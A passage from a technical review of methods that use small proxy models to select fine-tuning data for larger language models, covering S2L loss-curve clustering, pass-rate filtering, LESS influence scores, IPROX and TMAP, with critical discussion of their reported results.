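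A model can also learn an example slowly because the answer is bad. The researchers read 250 examples from the hardest 1% and found six noisy ones, or 2.4%. By comparison, a cleaned version of Alpaca made by other people drops 0.47% of the original dataset as noise. The two may define noise differently, but a higher rate among the hardest examples makes sense, since a model is unlikely to learn a wrong or garbled response quickly.

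### Clustering the whole loss curve

In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) use each example's whole training history, whereas the learning percentage reduces it to one number and selects examples from one end of the ranking. S2L also doesn't prefer hard examples. They train a small model on the pool and record its loss on every example at regular intervals, which gives each example a curve, such as 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 1.1. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, usually into 100 clusters, and treats each source of data separately.

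S2L selects from the smallest cluster first, and at each step it divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining clusters. Suppose the budget is 30 examples and there are three clusters of 4, 20 and 76. The smallest cluster's share is 10, but it has only 4 examples, so S2L keeps all of them. S2L then splits the remaining 26 places equally, taking 13 random examples from each of the other two clusters. An example in the largest cluster therefore has a 17% chance of being selected, compared with 100% for one in the smallest.

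Two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, so training on one makes the other largely redundant. S2L infers this similarity from the losses. If the difference between two examples' losses stays close to zero at every recorded point in training, it can't be rising or falling steeply between one point and the next. The slope of that difference is the difference between the two gradients, so the gradients must be similar in the direction the parameters moved.

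Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between two examples' gradients on the large model. If the two examples' curves differ by at most ε on the small model, and each example's curve differs by at most δ between the small and large models, the bound grows with ε + 2δ. It also includes a term for the curvature of the loss, which remains even when the curves are identical.

That extra term is important because equal losses along the training path show little about the losses in other directions. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its losses on two examples are a² + (b − 1)² and a² + (b + 1)². Training on both from b = 0 changes only a, because their effects on b cancel. The two loss curves are then identical, even though one example pushes b up and the other pushes it down. Keeping only one of them would change the trained model.

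The assumption about δ is also demanding, because a 70-million-parameter model usually has much higher losses than a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's evidence supports a weaker claim, that examples that cluster together on Pythia-70M also have similar loss curves to one another on Pythia-2.8B, even where the shape of the curve differs between the two models. Selection only needs this weaker property, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The paper's guarantee that training on the subset ends near the full-data solution also loosens as clusters become more unequal in size, because sampling equally from each cluster gives small clusters extra weight.

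Most clusters from Pythia-70M's curves contained mainly one mathematical topic, and they matched the topics better than clusters based on the internal representations of a fully trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. This suggests that S2L covers different skills with little compute, whether or not the theorem holds.

The main experiments used MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics examples, with Pythia-70M as the filter. For Pythia-410M, a target about six times larger, 30,000 selected examples gave better accuracy than the full dataset. S2L led the next-best method by an average of 4.7 points over six tests at this budget and by 2.4 points with 100,000 examples. None of the competing methods beat random selection with 30,000 examples. For larger targets, the average accuracies over the six tests were:

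| Target model | Size relative to filter | Examples selected | Random | S2L | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 39 times | 50,000 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 54 times | half the pool | – | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 times | half the pool | – | 48.2 | 50.4 |

The Phi-2 experiment is the most informative because it includes a comparison with random selection, which S2L beats by 3.2 points. But the smaller dataset saved no training time, because the model went through the 50,000 examples about 16 times, making the run as long as the one on the full dataset. The other two experiments did halve training, but they didn't include a random half for comparison, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. The paper's claim about a filter 100 times smaller rests on the Llama-2 result, which is the weakest. Most of its scores are close to or better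 than those from the full dataset, but accuracy on SimulEq, a test of simultaneous equations, fell from 50.2 to 31.9.

S2L also worked outside mathematics, on summarizing radiology reports. Pythia-1B trained on 30,000 selected examples, about half of the available data, did about as well as the same model trained on all the data on one measure of similarity to the doctors' summaries, and better on two others. Training on 30,000 random examples gave worse results than the full data on all three. In the mathematics experiments, it made little difference to replace the filter with GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, or to train the filter on only 100,000 examples before recording its losses on the whole pool.

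Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of data. In *Hidden Cartographer* (2026), most of the pool has no expert answers yet, so the small model first trains on answers that the target model generated. Long reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, are harder to handle. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that these traces contain so many abandoned attempts and second thoughts that perplexity and loss reduction over training become unreliable. They also want to avoid the full training run that S2L needs.

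Their method, SFTProbe, works on the target model itself. It trains a small add-on to the model for a few hundred steps to find the directions in which fine-tuning mostly moves the parameters. It then shifts the model along each direction to the point where the curvature of the loss changes sign, and measures the loss on the first 1,000 tokens of each trace. These losses replace the training curve in the clustering. Checking several directions instead of a single path also addresses the problem with parameters a and b. SFTProbe's average accuracy over ten tests was 57.8%, the same as for an earlier method of theirs that needed a complete training run. If a short probe of the target is enough, there is less reason to use a smaller model.

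### Problems that a small model fails

A more direct way to measure difficulty is to have a small model attempt each problem, then check its answer. Like the correction in *ZPD Detector*, this needs checkable answers and extra computation, but the result is easier to interpret than perplexity.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced 59,029 questions to a training set of 1,000, called s1K, partly by selecting questions that two Qwen models failed to solve. A Gemini model had written a reasoning trace and a solution for each question. After removing badly formatted examples, they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remaining questions and dropped every question that either model solved, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with longer reasoning traces. They took 384 of the final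 1,000 examples from sources they considered good enough to need no further filtering.

The target model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so half of this filter is the target model filtering its own training data. The researchers used two models so that one model's careless mistake was less likely to keep an easy question in the dataset. The 7B model changes the outcome only for questions that it solves and the 32B model doesn't. There are probably few of these, so *s1* is better evidence for filtering by failure than for filtering with a weak model.

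On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model trained on s1K solved 15 (50.0%). Training on 1,000 random examples gave 11 (36.7%), and training on all 59,000 gave 16 (53.3%), only one more than s1K. On MATH500, a larger set of competition problems, the scores were 93.0% for s1K, 90.6% for the random set and 92.8% for the full pool. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, they were 57.6%, 52.0% and 58.1%.

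The 1,000 longest reasoning traces gave 90.4% on MATH500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, higher than any other set. They probably did worse than s1K on AIME24, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.7 points worse to no difference.

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that quality, difficulty and diversity all matter, but their comparisons don't isolate the effect of selecting by failed attempts. They chose the random set without the difficulty filter or the diversity step, and the longest set using length as the measure of difficulty. They also found that only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K were correct. They accepted this because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning rather than the answers.

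### Hard problems and broken ones

Selecting the problems a small model fails tends to raise the proportion with wrong reference answers, because the model will almost always "fail" a problem whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of a pool has wrong reference answers, and a small model solves three-quarters of the rest. Keeping only the failures raises the share with wrong reference answers from 2% to about 7.5%.

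In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small model to filter out easy mathematics problems and a stronger one to filter out those that are too hard or faulty. Starting from 3.3 million problems, they kept the roughly 815,000 that Qwen3-8B failed in all four attempts with its reasoning mode turned off. They then kept only those that the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B solved at least once in five attempts with reasoning on, which removed 44% of the remaining problems. The first filter still keeps some problems that the small model can solve, since the model has a 32% chance of failing all four attempts at a problem it solves a quarter of the time.

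They also compared ways to choose 100,000 problems for training Qwen2.5-7B. Preferring problems that Qwen3-8B never solved gave an average score of 44.7 on four tests, against 37.2 for random selection. The gain was largest on AIME24, but there was none on AIME25. Selecting by a score that, like IFD, compares an answer's probability with and without the question gave 31.9, which was worse than random. Qwen3-8B is slightly larger than the target model, so the result supports using pass rates to select data but doesn't show that a weaker model's pass rates would work.

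*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check for questions that a model answers with a search tool. The developers kept a question if a strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. They found that when the weak model does better than the strong one, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong, so the weak model helps to find faulty questions as well as easy ones.

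Two other papers support removing easy problems. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on hard mathematics tests. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a software-engineering model resolved 57.8% of its test issues when the training data excluded problems that the sampled attempts always or never solved, compared with 54.2% without this filter. Both versions trained only on successful attempts, so problems that were never solved could not have contributed to either, and the improvement must come mainly from dropping the problems that were always solved.

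### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

Many recipes also set a maximum difficulty, especially for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers to each problem and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none earns a higher reward than the others, so reinforcement-learning recipes usually select problems of medium difficulty. In supervised training, a problem that the model never solves can still be useful because a stronger model or a person has supplied the solution, which is why *s1* keeps only failures.

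A weak model is a riskier filter when it selects problems by pass rate, because the target's own pass rate has to fall in the right range. It isn't enough for the two models to rank problems in the same order. If the small model never solves a problem that the target solves half the time, the filter discards one of the most useful problems in the pool. If the small model solves half its attempts and the target solves all of them, the filter keeps a problem that the target learns nothing from.

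Even so, some developers have used another model's pass rates. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, they filtered the data with a 7-billion-parameter model. In an earlier test, they had trained that smaller model on mathematics problems, and its rewards barely rose until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard for it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) reuses CodeLlama-Instruct's recorded attempts at programming problems and drops the problems that model always or never solved, leaving 11,937. For a second dataset, which had attempts by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, it uses the pass rates of whichever model was weaker on average, though that model was weak only compared with the other.

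More often, developers use the model they are about to train, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026). *Vela* (2026) uses another filter that needs little compute: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its reasoning turned off. The model answers each task four times, and the researchers keep the tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. The same model, with reasoning on, then writes the training examples for one version of the dataset, and a far larger model writes them for the other. Even when the same model filters the tasks and writes the examples, it is weaker as a filter because it does less computation on each task.

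Difficulty varies between models, which is one reason to prefer the target's own pass rates. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) sorts school mathematics questions by how often each of several small models solves them in 64 attempts, and the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) ranked examples by the probability the target model assigns to them, and found that the best difficulty also depends on the model's capacity and the length of training. A result from a 32-billion-parameter model, such as that of *s1*, may therefore not carry over to a smaller one. In Gao and colleagues' tests, training Qwen2.5-7B on LIMO, a set of only 817 examples, lowered its mathematics score slightly, from 26.2 to 25.2. However, they used the same number of epochs for every dataset, so the model trained on LIMO also received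 very little training.

The target's own estimate isn't always better, though. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares filtering problems by an external model's pass rates with filtering them by the target's pass rates, measured before training. The external model's pass rates gave better results on average, but not on every test. Remeasuring the target's pass rates during training worked better than either, presumably because problems become easier as the model learns.

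## Can a small model tell which examples will help a particular task?

Loss curves and pass rates show how a model learns an example or how hard the example is, but not which tasks it would help with. Someone who wants a model to answer questions in Bengali has to find the relevant examples in a pool that also contains essays, mathematics and hate-speech labels. An influence score estimates an example's usefulness for a task by predicting how much training on it would lower the loss on another example, such as a sample question from that task.

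The prediction comes from the two examples' gradients, each of which has one number for every parameter. Training on a candidate example z moves the parameters θ a small step against its gradient, with a size set by the learning rate η. If the step is small enough, the loss on a task example z′ changes by approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

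The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a training step that lowers the loss on the candidate also lowers it on the task example.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01, and the task example's gradient is (2, 1). Three candidates then have the following influence:

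| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Predicted change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.07 |
| B | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.03 |

Training on A should improve performance on the task, training on B should make no difference, and training on C should make performance worse. A doesn't have to share any words or even a language with the task example, because the calculation uses only the gradients.

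The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, so it becomes less reliable as steps get larger. Like IFD, it doesn't account for near-duplicates.

### How LESS computes the score

LESS adds up these predictions over a training run, as an earlier method called TracIn did to find mislabelled examples. In the original experiments, LESS had 285 solved examples for MMLU, 69 for the reasoning test BBH, and nine for TyDiQA, a multilingual test in which the model finds answers in a passage.

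*LESS* begins with a brief warm-up because the gradients depend on the model's state during training, and that state depends on the data the method has yet to choose. It trains the filter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a copy after each one. The warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to the layers. For Llama-2-7B, the gradient of these matrices is less than 2% of the size of the model.

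The second step is to correct for Adam, the optimizer that most developers use for instruction tuning. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, and it also blends in earlier gradients. Suppose recent gradients have been about 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. If we ignore the blending, Adam turns candidate C's gradient from (−2, 1) into (−0.2, 1). The dot product with the task gradient is now 0.6 instead of −3, so an example that would be harmful under plain gradient descent is mildly helpful under Adam. LESS therefore compares the task gradient with the step that Adam would take on the candidate, using the gradient averages Adam stored during the warm-up.

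Even the LoRA gradients are too large to store for every example, so LESS compresses each one to 8,192 numbers. Each number is a sum of all the gradient's entries with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. These random projections approximately preserve dot products, which are all the method needs. The compressed gradients for a pool of about 270,000 examples take 17.7 gigabytes and can be reused for any number of tasks.

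Finally, LESS replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It does this because an example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its response, and averages over fewer tokens tend to be larger. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, has a short response and the gradient (6, −3). Its dot product with (2, 1) is 9, which puts it ahead of A, but its cosine similarity is only 0.60, against 0.99 for A, because it points in a rather different direction. In the original experiments, selecting by dot product strongly favoured short examples and led to markedly worse models.

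With Γ for the Adam step and a sum over the saved copies of the model, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i. If the task has several parts, such as TyDiQA's nine languages, LESS averages the task gradients within each part and gives a candidate its highest score on any part. It then keeps the top 5% of the pool.

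A filter for LESS apparently needs some warm-up training on the data, whereas GPT-2 can compute useful IFD scores without further training. With Llama-2-7B as both filter and target, the average score on the three tests was 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for LESS. Using the pretrained model's gradients without a warm-up gave 46.2, almost no better than random. That version also had to omit the Adam correction, because the optimizer had no records from earlier training, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference. Warming up on the entire pool raised the LESS average to 50.5.

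For a Bengali question from TyDiQA, two simpler methods, one based on word frequencies and one on the model's internal representations, ranked other Bengali texts highest, including examples of hate-speech detection and filling in missing words. LESS, which uses gradients, ranked an English example highest, but that example involved the same task as TyDiQA, answering a question from a passage. This is a single hand-picked case, but LESS also beat both methods on all three benchmarks.

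### Choosing for a different model

A small filter model and a large target model have different numbers of parameters, so their gradients can't be compared directly, but the similarities between examples within each model can be. If candidate A is closer to the task than candidate C in the small model's gradients, and the same holds in the large model's, both models will rank A above C. *LESS* states the condition more strictly, as roughly equal dot products in both models, but ranking only requires the similarities to be in the same order.

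The main test used Llama-2-7B as the filter for Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, a model from another family. All selections contained 5% of the pool:

| Target model | Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Random | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chosen by Llama-2-7B | 54.6 | 57.5 | 49.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | Self-filtering | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | Full pool | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
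| Mistral-7B | Random | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Chosen by Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Self-filtering | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Full pool | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

Llama-2-7B's selections beat random ones in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. They did about as well as self-filtering: the averages for Llama-2-13B are 54.0 with the smaller filter and 53.1 with self-filtering, and both are 59.4 for Mistral-7B. The scores are means over three random seeds, with standard deviations of up to 2.4 points on TyDiQA, so the small differences between the two filters mean little.

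This shows that influence scores carry over between models, but it is less informative about weak filters, because Llama-2-7B is about half the size of one target and about the same size as the other. More strikingly, *LESS* claims that Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, could select useful data for larger Pythia models, which share its architecture and training data, even though it couldn't do the tasks itself. This is plausible because the task examples come with answers, so the filter doesn't have to find them.

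### Filters with 135 million parameters

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tested very small filters across a wider range of models. The target model was Llama 2 7B, and the pool was Tulu V2, which has about 198,000 instruction examples. The five tasks were BBH, TyDiQA, GSM8K, the programming test Codex, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The researchers first checked whether influence scores predict anything when a model selects its own training data. They sorted the pool by similarity to the task examples, divided it into ten bands, and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. When they measured similarity with LESS, the loss on the task examples rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar. They found little or no such pattern when they used text embeddings or the model's hidden states.

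Accuracy followed the scores less closely than loss did. On four of the five tasks, the bands that LESS rated as more similar generally produced more accurate models. But within the most similar band, examples chosen by text embeddings produced more accurate models than those chosen by LESS on four tasks, despite a much higher loss. The influence score estimates the loss on a few worked answers well, but that loss only roughly predicts how often the model will answer new questions correctly, and *LESS* lists this problem among its limitations. With several newer models and a different pool, the scores still tracked loss well but accuracy less consistently.

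The researchers also changed the way LESS uses the scores. LESS ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any task example, which can fill the budget with candidates that all match the same few task examples. Suppose the best candidates for one task example score 0.9 and 0.8, and the best for another scores 0.4. With room for two, the original rule selects the 0.9 and the 0.8. A round-robin rule takes the best remaining candidate for each task example in turn, so it selects the 0.9 and the 0.4. The original rule did consistently worse on three of the five tasks, while round-robin selection tended to do best at small budgets.

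For the test of small filters, the researchers used round-robin selection with budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. They repeated the whole LESS procedure, including the warm-up, with four other models:

| Filter model | Parameters | Result with Llama 2 7B as the target |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135 million | Matched or beat random selection on all five tasks |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | Matched or beat random selection on all five tasks |
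| Pythia-160M | 160 million | No better than random on several tasks |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | Beat self-filtering on three of five tasks |

Both SmolLM models have about a fiftieth of the target's parameters, yet on some tasks they selected better data than Llama 2 7B selected for itself. This happened mostly at larger budgets, where small filters beat self-filtering on three tasks. These wins are less impressive because LESS's advantage over random selection shrinks as the budget grows, which makes self-filtering easier to beat. The paper reports the results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table of values, and "matched or beat" covers both ties and clear wins.

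Pythia-160M's poor results are harder to explain. Size isn't the reason, because it is slightly larger than the SmolLM models. Coming from a different family than the target doesn't fully explain the results either, because the SmolLM models do too. Selecting data may have been easier for Pythia-14M in *LESS*, where the targets were other Pythia models.

Comparing the two SmolLM models gives little evidence that the amount of pretraining explains how well a model filters data. SmolLM was pretrained on 600 billion tokens and SmolLM2 on 2 trillion. SmolLM2 was the better filter on BBH and GSM8K at low budgets, but SmolLM equalled or beat it on the other tasks. The researchers conclude that the relationship is unclear and that choosing a filter needs more study.

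A model may also suit one kind of score and not another. In the S2L experiments on mathematics, Pythia-160M's loss curves were about as useful as those of other small models. The targets and data were different, so this is only a hint, but LESS users can't assume that a filter that worked for another method will work for theirs. The safest course is to test a small filter on the task and compare it with random selection before scoring a large pool.

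LESS also chose shorter examples than text embeddings or hidden states did on all five tasks, despite the switch to cosine similarity. IFD, by contrast, tends to select long responses. LESS's bias toward short examples may be harmless or even correct for a task with short answers, such as TyDiQA, but it could hurt performance on tasks that need long explanations.

### Building the filter from the target

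Ready-made small models come only in the sizes their developers released, and their gradients may not resemble the target model's. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces IPROX, a method that compresses the target model and then trains the compressed version to have gradients similar to the target's.

The compression replaces each large weight matrix W with a product of two thinner matrices, A and B. For example, a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries. If A has 1,000 columns and B has 1,000 rows, together they have 8 million. The standard way to find A and B is to break W into components with singular value decomposition (SVD) and keep the largest ones, which makes AB as close as possible to W.

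An approximation close to W doesn't necessarily give similar influence scores. In a test on a small artificial network, Chen and colleagues found that moderate compression by SVD hardly changed the loss but quickly disrupted the ranking of examples by influence. Some errors in W matter much more than others. For a single training example, let h be the input to a layer and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. An error E in the weights changes the loss by about δᵀEh, so errors have the largest effect where the inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to the output.

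IPROX therefore weights the errors before applying SVD. It minimizes

$$\left\|C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W-AB)\,C_h^{1/2}\right\|^2$$

where C_h and C_δ are the averages of hhᵀ and δδᵀ over a small sample of data. Suppose W is a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and there is room for only one component. Ordinary SVD keeps the 3. But if the second input is typically four times as large as the first, and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs, the weighted values are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8. The weighted version keeps the 2, because the network uses that weight on much larger inputs.

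A theorem in the paper bounds the average change in a layer's contribution to the influence scores by the size of the typical error δᵀEh. The theorem assumes, among other things, that δ and Eh are not close to perpendicular for almost any example. But vectors with thousands of entries often are close to perpendicular, and the bound becomes very loose as δ and Eh approach a right angle. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, while errors accumulate through the network.

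The second stage is meant to repair these accumulated errors. IPROX runs the target and the compressed model on the same examples and adjusts the compressed model until their gradients point in similar directions. The two sets of gradients have different shapes, so the method first converts the target's gradient for W into the equivalent gradients for A and B. A second objective keeps training stable by keeping the compressed model's output probabilities close to the target's. Together, the two stages use about 1% of the candidate pool.

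The experiments used Dolly as the pool. Each filter chose 5% of it for each of three tests. The influence calculation was simpler than in LESS, with one epoch of warm-up and no Adam correction or random projection. The results for Qwen3-4B as the target were:

| Filter model | Parameters | MMLU | BBH | TyDiQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ready-made | 1.7 billion | 69.65 | 74.44 | 47.35 | 63.81 |
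| IPROX | 1.5 billion | 69.94 | 74.62 | 47.98 | 64.18 |
| IPROX | 2.2 billion | 70.08 | 74.72 | 48.45 | 64.42 |
| IPROX | 3.1 billion | 70.15 | 75.18 | 50.63 | 65.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-filtering | 4 billion | 69.90 | 74.62 | 49.56 | 64.69 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter IPROX filter beat the slightly larger ready-made model by only 0.37 points on average. On BBH, which has 920 test questions, the difference was fewer than two questions, and the table has no standard deviations. The pattern across models is more convincing than any one gap. Chen and colleagues tested three IPROX sizes for each of four target models, and all twelve filters had a higher average than the ready-made one.

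However, Qwen3-4B is the only target for which this comparison included an IPROX filter smaller than the ready-made one. For Llama3.2-3B, the smallest IPROX filter had 1.3 billion parameters and averaged 47.54, while a ready-made filter had 1 billion and averaged 47.35. The size differences were even larger for Gemma3-4B and Qwen2-7B. Some of IPROX's advantage may therefore come from its filters having more parameters.

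The weighting clearly helps the method. Using ordinary SVD instead in the first stage lowered the smallest Llama filter's average from 47.54 to 44.94, well below the ready-made model's. Compression also has a limit. With 90% of the parameters in the compressible layers removed, the average for Llama3.2-3B was 46.67, again below the ready-made model's. IPROX seems best suited to making a filter perhaps a third to three-quarters of the target's size, a much less extreme reduction than using a 135-million-parameter model.

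The 3.1-billion-parameter filter beat self-filtering by 0.63 points, which is odd because IPROX tries to reproduce the target's influence scores. A perfect copy would have matched self-filtering's 64.69. Either the difference is chance, or some of the copy's errors improved the selection. Chen and colleagues found that IPROX filters chose more varied data for Llama3.2-3B than a ready-made filter did. That variety may help, but they don't compare it with the variety of self-filtered data.

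They report running times only for Llama3.2-3B, on a single GH200 processor:

| Filter model | Building the filter | Computing influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, self-filtering | – | about 90 minutes | about 90 minutes |
| Llama3.2-1B, ready-made | – | about 40 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| IPROX | 5–7 minutes | 38–44 minutes | 43–51 minutes |

IPROX takes roughly half as long as self-filtering but slightly longer than the ready-made model. The building time seems to cover a single training run for the second stage, but Chen and colleagues searched over three learning rates and four weights for the output objective. If a user had to try all twelve combinations at three to five minutes each, the search would take 36 to 60 minutes and cancel most or all of the time saved. Settings that work for one model may also work for another, which would make the search unnecessary.

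A more serious gap is that the results include neither a model trained on a random 5% of Dolly nor the target model with no further training. The comparisons show that IPROX tends to choose better data than other filters, but not that choosing data by influence was worthwhile here. The two weakest methods in the paper averaged 63.63 and 63.67 on Qwen3-4B. One was a filter made by deleting some of the target's layers, and the other was a small model trained to predict influence scores. The best method averaged only 1.7 points more than the worst, and these figures don't show where random selection would fall in that range, or whether the original Qwen3-4B would have scored higher than all of them.

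### Testing examples in the prompt

Another way to test whether examples help with a task, without computing gradients, is to put them in a model's prompt as demonstrations. Han and Huang used this idea to score single examples by how much they lowered the IFD of related requests. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how to combine existing scores. Its method, TMAP (Task-Model Adaptation with efficient Proxies), isn't a weak filter in the usual sense, because the "proxies" are low-compute tests run on the target model itself.

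TMAP starts with several scores for each example, such as IFD computed with GPT-2, response length, perplexity and a language model's quality grade. It gives each score a weight between 0 and 1, adds up the weighted scores, and ranks the pool by the total. To test a set of weights, it puts top-ranked examples in the target's prompt in five groups of three and measures how many questions the target answers correctly from a small sample chosen to represent a larger test. A search algorithm uses the result to propose new weights, and the process repeats about 200 times. The target trains only after this search, on the top-ranked part of the pool.

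For GSM8K, the researchers selected 30% of its roughly 7,500 training problems. All three targets had already been through instruction tuning:

| Target model | No further training | Random 30% | TMAP 30% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.67 | 50.80 | 55.42 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.08 | 75.28 | 79.00 | 75.36 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.10 | 61.49 | 65.96 | 64.67 |

TMAP beat random selection by about four points on every model, but only Mistral-7B benefited from the training. Qwen2.5-7B showed no gain, and Llama3-8B lost six points even with the selected data. Without the pre-training-run scores in the first column, all three results would look like successes. The IPROX experiments lack these baselines, so they don't show whether training improved the models.

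The search took about 10 hours for Llama3-8B on two A100 processors, at three minutes per set of weights, not counting the time to compute the original scores. Song and colleagues estimate that training the model for one epoch to test each set would have taken 220 hours. The method also assumes that good demonstrations make good training examples, and it tests each set of weights with only 15 demonstrations, while the target model later trains on more than 2,000 examples. The researchers report that performance with demonstrations and performance after training followed similar trends, and the gains over random selection suggest that the approximation was good enough in these cases.

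The best weights differed widely between models. The quality grade had a weight of 0.97 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B, while IFD's weight ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 across the three models. Little can be concluded from the individual weights, because the scores overlap and quite different weights can select similar examples. Giving all the models the same weights is a better test of whether they need different data. When Song and colleagues chose one set of weights using the three models' average test results, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for Mistral-7B, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9 for Llama3-8B, but each model still did better than with random selection.

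## Why do small and large models agree about examples, and where do they differ?

A small filter can replace self-filtering only if it puts the examples in roughly the same order as the target model would, or in a different order that works equally well. Li and colleagues measured this agreement for IFD by scoring three datasets with LLaMA2-7B and four smaller models. Each cell below gives the Spearman correlation between a small model's ranking and LLaMA2-7B's, followed by the share of the top 5% that the two have in common:

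| Filter model | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM (70,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.679 / 28% | 0.788 / 24% | 0.802 / 42% |
| GPT-2-large (774 million) | 0.682 / 26% | 0.820 / 21% | 0.848 / 44% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.693 / 27% | 0.818 / 18% | 0.855 / 44% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | 0.802 / 38% | 0.876 / 33% | 0.893 / 52% |

When GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B each select 5% of a dataset, their selections overlap five to eight times as much as the 5% expected by chance, but most of the selected examples still differ. On Alpaca, the two selections have about 730 of 2,600 examples in common.

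The overlap on Alpaca rises to 41% at a budget of 10% and 49% at 15%, which Li and colleagues take as further evidence of agreement. But any two selections overlap more as they grow, until they are identical at a budget of 100%. The overlap falls from 5.6 times the random level at a budget of 5% to 3.3 times at 15%.

Mekala and colleagues measured agreement on the learning percentage, which depends on how early in training a model learns an example. They compared OPT filters with OPT-13B, using Kendall's coefficient:

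| Filter model | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A coefficient of 0.52 means the two models order 76% of pairs of examples the same way. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, close to GPT-2's result on Alpaca.

Overlap here means intersection over union, the number of examples that both models select divided by the number that at least one selects. Two selections of 100 examples with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. Overlap with OPT-13B rose with the size of the filter model up to 2.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, as did the quality of the trained model. Kendall's coefficient, which compares how two models rank the whole pool, kept rising. OPT-6.7B therefore ranked the pool more like OPT-13B than the 2.7-billion-parameter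 model did, but agreed with OPT-13B no better about which examples to keep.

Because overlap was lower at small budgets, Mekala and colleagues recommend a filter model of at least 2.7 billion parameters for small selections and consider 350 million enough for larger ones. Part of the drop in overlap is expected, since smaller selections overlap less even when chosen at random. Two random thirds of a pool have an intersection over union of about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.015 for two random 3% selections.

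### Why similar rankings select different examples

A Spearman correlation of 0.679 implies a typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank of 23% of the pool, or about 12,000 places on Alpaca. A difference of that size usually doesn't affect whether an example in the middle of the ranking is selected. But a 5% selection includes only the top 2,600 examples, so a much smaller difference can exclude an example near the top.

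The models also agree less about the top-scoring examples than their overall correlations suggest. If their scores followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlations, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B would share about 39% of their top 5% on Alpaca and about half on Alpaca-GPT4. They actually share 28% on Alpaca and 24% on Alpaca-GPT4.

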